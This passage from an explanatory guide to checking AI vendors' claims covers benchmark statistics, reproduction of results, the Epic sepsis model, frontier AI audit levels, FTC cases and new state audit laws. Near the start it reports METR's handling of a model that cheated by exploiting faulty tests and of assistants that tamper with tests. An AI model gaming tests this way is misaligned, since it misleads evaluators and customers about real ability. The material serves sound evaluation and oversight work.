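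| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but counting it as success overstates that ability, because exploiting a faulty test doesn't accomplish real work. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model.

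When the rule matters this much, the best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the test again, as Cursor did. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should report the result under every reasonable rule. The report should list the rate of cheating separately, because a customer will want to know if an assistant tampers with tests. METR warns that this rate can also depend on how the instructions are worded, so it may differ in actual use.

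### The margin of error

Even with perfect tasks and fair counting, a difference of three points may be luck, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would give slightly different scores. Suppose first that the vendor's two versions took separate sets of 500 tasks. The 95% interval for the difference is

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27/500 + 0.70 × 0.30/500) = 0.03 ± 0.056

The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2.6 to +8.6 percentage points, so the new version might be worse. Each version would have to be tested on about 1,740 tasks for the range around a three-point difference to just exclude zero.

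If both versions took the same 500 tasks, the evaluator can pair the results task by task. Tasks that both versions solved, or both failed, reveal nothing about which is better. Only the others matter. If b is the share of tasks that only the new version solved and c the share that only the old one solved, the interval is

(b − c) ± 1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n]

The table shows two ways in which the same totals could arise.

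| | Results almost unrelated | Results closely related |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions solved the task | 255 | 335 |
| Only the new version solved it | 110 | 30 |
| Only the old version solved it | 95 | 15 |
| Neither solved it | 40 | 120 |
| Scores | 73% and 70% | 73% and 70% |
| 95% interval for the difference | −2.6 to +8.6 points | +0.4 to +5.6 points |

In the last column, the new version is probably better. But most of the interval lies below the five points the customer wanted, so the improvement may not justify the price.

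The scores alone can't show which column is right, so the customer needs item-level data, meaning the result for each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers and researchers should routinely publish these data, because every benchmark run produces them and most people then throw them away. The paper also presents OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Item-level data help with earlier steps too. For example, a task that weak models pass and strong models fail may have a wrong answer key.

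Publishing test questions lets developers train on them. A vendor can avoid this by releasing only each task's ID number and whether each version solved it, which is all the calculation requires.

Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These checks matter more as the leading models become closer in performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which 29 could no longer separate the best models well.

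The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for faulty tests, contamination or a badly chosen harness. It also treats the tasks as independent, although SWE-bench's tasks come from just 12 software projects, and a model that struggles with one task may struggle with others from the same project. Models can also give different answers on different days, so the customer should run each version several times.

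### Repeating the test

Repeating a developer's tests independently can expose mistakes and selective reporting. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, runs its own tests of leading models. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 to check CAIS's own set-up. CAIS also found and fixed several problems in the testing software.

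CAIS's result is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score accurately. It is much weaker evidence of the model's coding ability, because CAIS used the same benchmark, and about 30% of that benchmark's tasks seem to be broken. To test the model's ability as well as the reported score, someone has to repeat the comparison with new tasks. If people grade the results, they shouldn't know which version produced them.

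An outside evaluator may fail to reproduce a developer's score because of a problem in the evaluator's set-up, such as a harness that discards the model's reasoning or a time limit that is too short. Before accusing the developer of exaggerating, the evaluator should run a few of the developer's examples in the developer's set-up. If the results match the developer's, the evaluator can change one setting at a time to find out what lowers the score.

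### Results in the place of use

A system can pass every earlier step and still perform poorly in use. Many American hospitals use Epic's software for patient records, and Epic supplied them with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

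*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

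Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert threshold would have altered the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it wouldn't have changed the AUC. In 2022 the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found a deeper problem in Michigan data from 2018 to 2020, which predate the overhaul. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had started tests or treatment. Hospitals want a warning before doctors suspect anything, but the model seems to have been picking up suspicions the doctors already had, which is a failure of construct validity.

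But a system with a poor AUC may still be useful. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which the model's alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacists may account for much of the improvement. Still, the trial measured treatment times and patient outcomes, which hospitals care about and accuracy figures don't measure.

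For the coding assistant, the customer could randomly assign real bugs to the old and new versions for a month. It could then compare outcomes such as the time until a fix is ready and the share of fixes that developers later have to undo. Asking developers which version feels faster isn't enough, because those in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### Claims of discovery

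A discovery happens once, so an evaluator can't score it over 500 tasks. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

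The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because "helped to discover" could describe anything from having the central idea to working through other people's results. An evaluator should split the claim into three:

1. The enzyme system exists and works as described. Other laboratories can test this by repeating the experiments.
2. It is new. Specialists can search earlier publications, but they should also ask groups in the field about unpublished work.
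3. Claude supplied an essential part of the discovery. Dated laboratory notes and the full record of the conversations would show who knew what, and when.

The third part resembles contamination. If Claude received the Copenhagen group's findings before it reached its conclusion, the conclusion is weaker evidence of what it can discover by itself. A direct test would give the same model the same starting material without those findings, run it several times, and see how often it reaches the same result. A failure would count against independent discovery, but Claude could still have contributed something the researchers had missed in four years, which nobody can judge without the records.

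Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* makes a claim that is easier to test. Anthropic gave two of its models a set of 15 protein targets and reports the hit rate, or share of designs that succeeded. It also links to the initial prompt and states that people had little involvement after that. Both models had overall hit rates above 20%, but the rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%.

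These are still the developer's own figures, and researchers had already studied many of the targets extensively, so the models may have learned about them in training. Anthropic also included two targets that it describes as novel, and an evaluator should look at those results separately. A laboratory interested in a single protein should run a small trial on it, since the average could hide a complete failure on that target.

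## Audits, access and legal duties behind vendor claims

A customer can test how well a coding assistant fixes bugs, but testing won't show whether the vendor trains its models on the customer's code. Checking such a claim requires an outsider with access to the company's non-public records, staff or systems. An audit provides that access and a stated standard to check the company against. Most vendors have never had one, so their customers must rely on advertising law and whatever contract terms they can negotiate.

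### What public testing can't show

Suppose a vendor tests ten equally good versions of its assistant and publishes only the best score. If scores typically vary by about two percentage points by chance, the best of the ten will beat their average by about three points, enough to look like an improvement. A customer who repeats the test will probably get a lower score but won't know why. An auditor with the vendor's logs could find the reason by counting the test runs.

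Other claims are even harder to check from outside. The claims in this table are invented.

| Vendor's claim | What an outsider can do | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our assistant fixes 73% of bugs" | Repeat the test on new bugs | Logs of every test the vendor ran |
| "We never train on your code" | Plant unusual text in the code and see whether a later model repeats it | Records of the training data |
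| "You get the same model that passed our safety tests" | Compare a sample of its answers with published ones | Records of which model runs where, and with what settings |
| "We delay any release that fails a safety test" | Almost nothing | Minutes of release decisions and interviews with staff |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an accurate test of one product can mislead people about the company. The company may use riskier versions internally or build them for particular customers. It may change a filter or give the model a new tool the day after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out long tasks. Thieves who copy the model from the company's servers can run it without the safeguards the tester saw.

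### Evaluation, verification and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine the companies that make the most capable AI models. The auditors would both verify the companies' statements and evaluate their systems. Suppose a company states that it tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks before releasing it. An auditor would verify the statement by confirming that the test took place and gave the reported result, and would evaluate the model by finding out whether it can help with cyberattacks. The proposed audits do both because the statement could be true even if the test was too easy to reveal anything.

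The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
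| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
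| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all companies near the forefront of AI and, in the near term, level 2 audits for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

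The strength of an audit's conclusion depends heavily on its level. At level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is much weaker than reporting that the model can't. At level 2, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its release rules. Either conclusion can go out of date within days, so under the proposal, certificates would lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially.

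The proposal also includes safeguards for independence:

- The auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and at level 3 the money has to come from somebody other than the company.
- Lead auditors hold no shares in the company.
- People wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction.
- Auditors keep their consulting work separate and disclose any financial ties.
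- Audit firms avoid depending on one client for much of their income.

The last of these will be difficult. Other professions often limit the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%, but a firm that earned all its income equally from six AI developers would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the limit for AI may have to be higher.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain business if audits became standard. The proposal covers safety and security at companies that develop leading models, but not at the many vendors that build products on those models. Applying its levels to a claim about accuracy is an extrapolation, though a sensible one.

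### What developers have committed to

An auditor can verify a company's commitments only if they are specific enough to check. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion.

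Independent checks were especially weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, in which a company's own staff check whether it follows its rules. Brundage and colleagues don't consider even a good internal audit independent enough, so these seven hadn't committed to even a weaker form of what they propose. An auditor at level 2 would also interview the people who make release decisions, but it was often unclear from the frameworks who had the final say. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break.

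These scores measure what the companies had written down, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they used. Two of them also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two papers aren't independent. The scores are also dated. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its framework in February 2026.

### Evidence before advertising

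In the United States, advertisers need evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, calls this evidence a "reasonable basis". Evidence gathered later doesn't excuse the advertiser, even if it shows that the claim was true. An advertiser who writes "tests show" must already have tests that support the claim. For claims that don't cite evidence, the amount required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would want. Boasts such as "the best assistant you'll ever use" usually escape the rule because nobody could prove or disprove them.

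The Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado shows how the rule applies to AI. Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was over 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing text. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, the tool was right about 53% of the time.

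A customer who believed the claim would have expected the tool to miss about two of every 100 AI-written blog posts. It would actually have missed about 47, close to the 50 or so that a coin toss would miss. The customer could have discovered this without an audit by testing the tool on 20 posts known to come from a chatbot. A tool that is 98% accurate would almost never miss more than three of them, while one that is 53% accurate would typically miss nine or ten.

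Workado's 98% figure may have been accurate for student essays. If so, it didn't hold for customers' work, much like Epic's figures for its sepsis model. The FTC didn't have to settle whether the figure was accurate for essays, because it alleged the claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it, and any one of these is enough.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The vote was 3–0. Under the main terms listed by the FTC, Workado can't make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance for several years.

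The terms don't include a fine. Breaking a final order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation, but a company that exaggerates for the first time may lose little more than the ability to keep making the claim. A loss that small would deter few companies under the deterrence calculation described earlier. Companies also can't be sure what evidence would satisfy the FTC. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring considers the standard for AI still unsettled, but expects it to require information about how the company trained and tested its model.

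The FTC brought other cases over claims about what AI products could do. In February 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. In April 2025 it finalised a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which had claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards.

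In December 2025 the FTC also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. That case concerned what people might do with the tool, so the reversal doesn't weaken the rule about evidence for performance claims. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of the leading AI companies (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). An investigation doesn't establish that any of them broke the law.

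### Audit laws in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. It applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York have similar safety laws that don't require these audits, and that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

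Each year, the company must hire an auditor to check whether it has published a safety framework, followed it, and met the law's other requirements on managing and disclosing catastrophic risk. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see whatever materials are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the company can require the auditor to read these materials on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

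The auditor's report must describe any material failures to comply, the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Under the audit provisions, the Attorney General also receives only a redacted copy, whereas Brundage and colleagues would give regulators the full report in some cases.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law doesn't apply to claims about accuracy or productivity.

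California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or carries out an audit covered by the law must be registered. The summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not mention any requirement for AI companies to be audited. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

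California's auditor independence rules loosened in one respect as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the final summary, the bill bans them from seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit. It also bans audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment, a broader rule that might cover some of the same cases.

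The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a register could lend credibility to poor audits. That is a fair criticism of a register by itself, since registration identifies auditors without assessing the quality of their work. The register at least lets people report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

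### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company would not be fined for ignoring it, though it would risk embarrassment.

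In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could learn much more than evaluators who visit once a year, because they can watch decisions as people make them. If they could examine anything that worried them, their access would resemble level 3 of the auditing proposal. But a company could embed evaluators and still show them very little. The value of the promise depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they can see, and whether they can publish a criticism without the company's permission.

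| Measure | Who has to act | Legal force | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC evidence rule | Advertisers in the US | Binding | Already applies |
| Illinois audits | Large AI developers | Binding | From 1 January 2028 |
| California register | AI auditors | Binding | From 1 January 2029 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Promised in September 2026 |

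### What a buyer can put in a contract

Of these measures, only the FTC's rule applies to an ordinary vendor's claim that its tool is 95% accurate, and the rule doesn't entitle customers to see the evidence. A buyer can ask for it in a contract, along with some of the access an auditor would have:

1. **The evidence.** The vendor hands over the tests behind its main claims, with the date, the version and the kind of data used. A vendor that advertises in the United States should already have this file, so a refusal is informative.
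2. **A trial on the buyer's own data.** The buyer picks the cases, keeps the right answers private, and agrees a pass mark with the vendor beforehand. The vendor can't train on the data.
3. **Error reporting.** The vendor tells the buyer within a fixed time, perhaps five working days, about any serious error that it or another customer finds.
4. **Notice of model changes.** The buyer gets 30 days' notice and can keep using the old version while testing the new one. This has to include changes by the vendor's own suppliers, since many products run on another company's model.
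5. **A right to test.** The buyer can test the product at any time, bring in an outside expert, and share the results with other customers. Without this term, a vendor's standard conditions may forbid it.
6. **A way out.** If the product fails a test, the buyer can leave without a penalty and get back any fees paid in advance.

The pass mark needs to allow for luck. Suppose a vendor says its tool is 95% accurate, and an insurer tests it on 200 random insurance claims. If the vendor is right, the insurer should expect about ten errors. If the contract treats 16 or more errors as a failure, a tool that is 95% accurate will fail only about 4% of the time, while one that is 90% accurate will fail about 86% of the time.

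A small firm usually can't negotiate terms like these with a large vendor. But it can run the trial during a free period and pay by the month, so it can leave without needing a special clause. Several small firms could also share the cost of one test if they use the product for similar work.

### Objections to audits

Auditors who depend on a company's fees have a reason to please it. Illinois bans pay that depends on an audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year may still be lenient with the client. Financial auditors failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues warn of the danger when auditors rely on a few large clients.

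A two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence that a different system can help (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. We can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most, and factory pollution is easier to measure than an AI company's safety. But Illinois could adopt all three changes without altering what its auditors examine.

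Companies also have some reason to worry about secrecy, because each auditor with access to a model is another person who could leak or steal it. Firms already manage similar risks when they let a possible buyer inspect their books, usually by admitting a small team under strict rules. Software could eventually let auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, though only on small models that weren't in commercial use. But a company may use security as an excuse to limit an auditor's access. An auditor who has to read a thousand pages without taking notes will miss things, so the audit report should list every restriction and every request the company refused.

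Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. A level 1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue at most about 0.1% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $2 million at least 15%. Illinois exempts the start-up, although customers may come to expect an audit anyway, which would favour large competitors. A start-up that builds on an audited model could cite that audit, but this would only partly reassure customers, because the start-up's own software might introduce new faults. For most small vendors, a trial on the customer's data is cheaper and more relevant than an audit.

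The most serious objection is that audits can check only paperwork. If a company promises to review safety tests before each release, an auditor who finds a signed form for every release could report full compliance even if the tests were useless. The Illinois law may make this worse because it fines companies that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise as little as possible. The law limits how little they can promise by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects, but a company can cover a subject vaguely.

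The best remedy is for auditors to repeat some of the company's tests and design others themselves, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The Illinois law doesn't explicitly require this, but it does require audit reports to describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. From 2028, an evaluator should therefore be able to see whether the auditor tested a model or only read about it.
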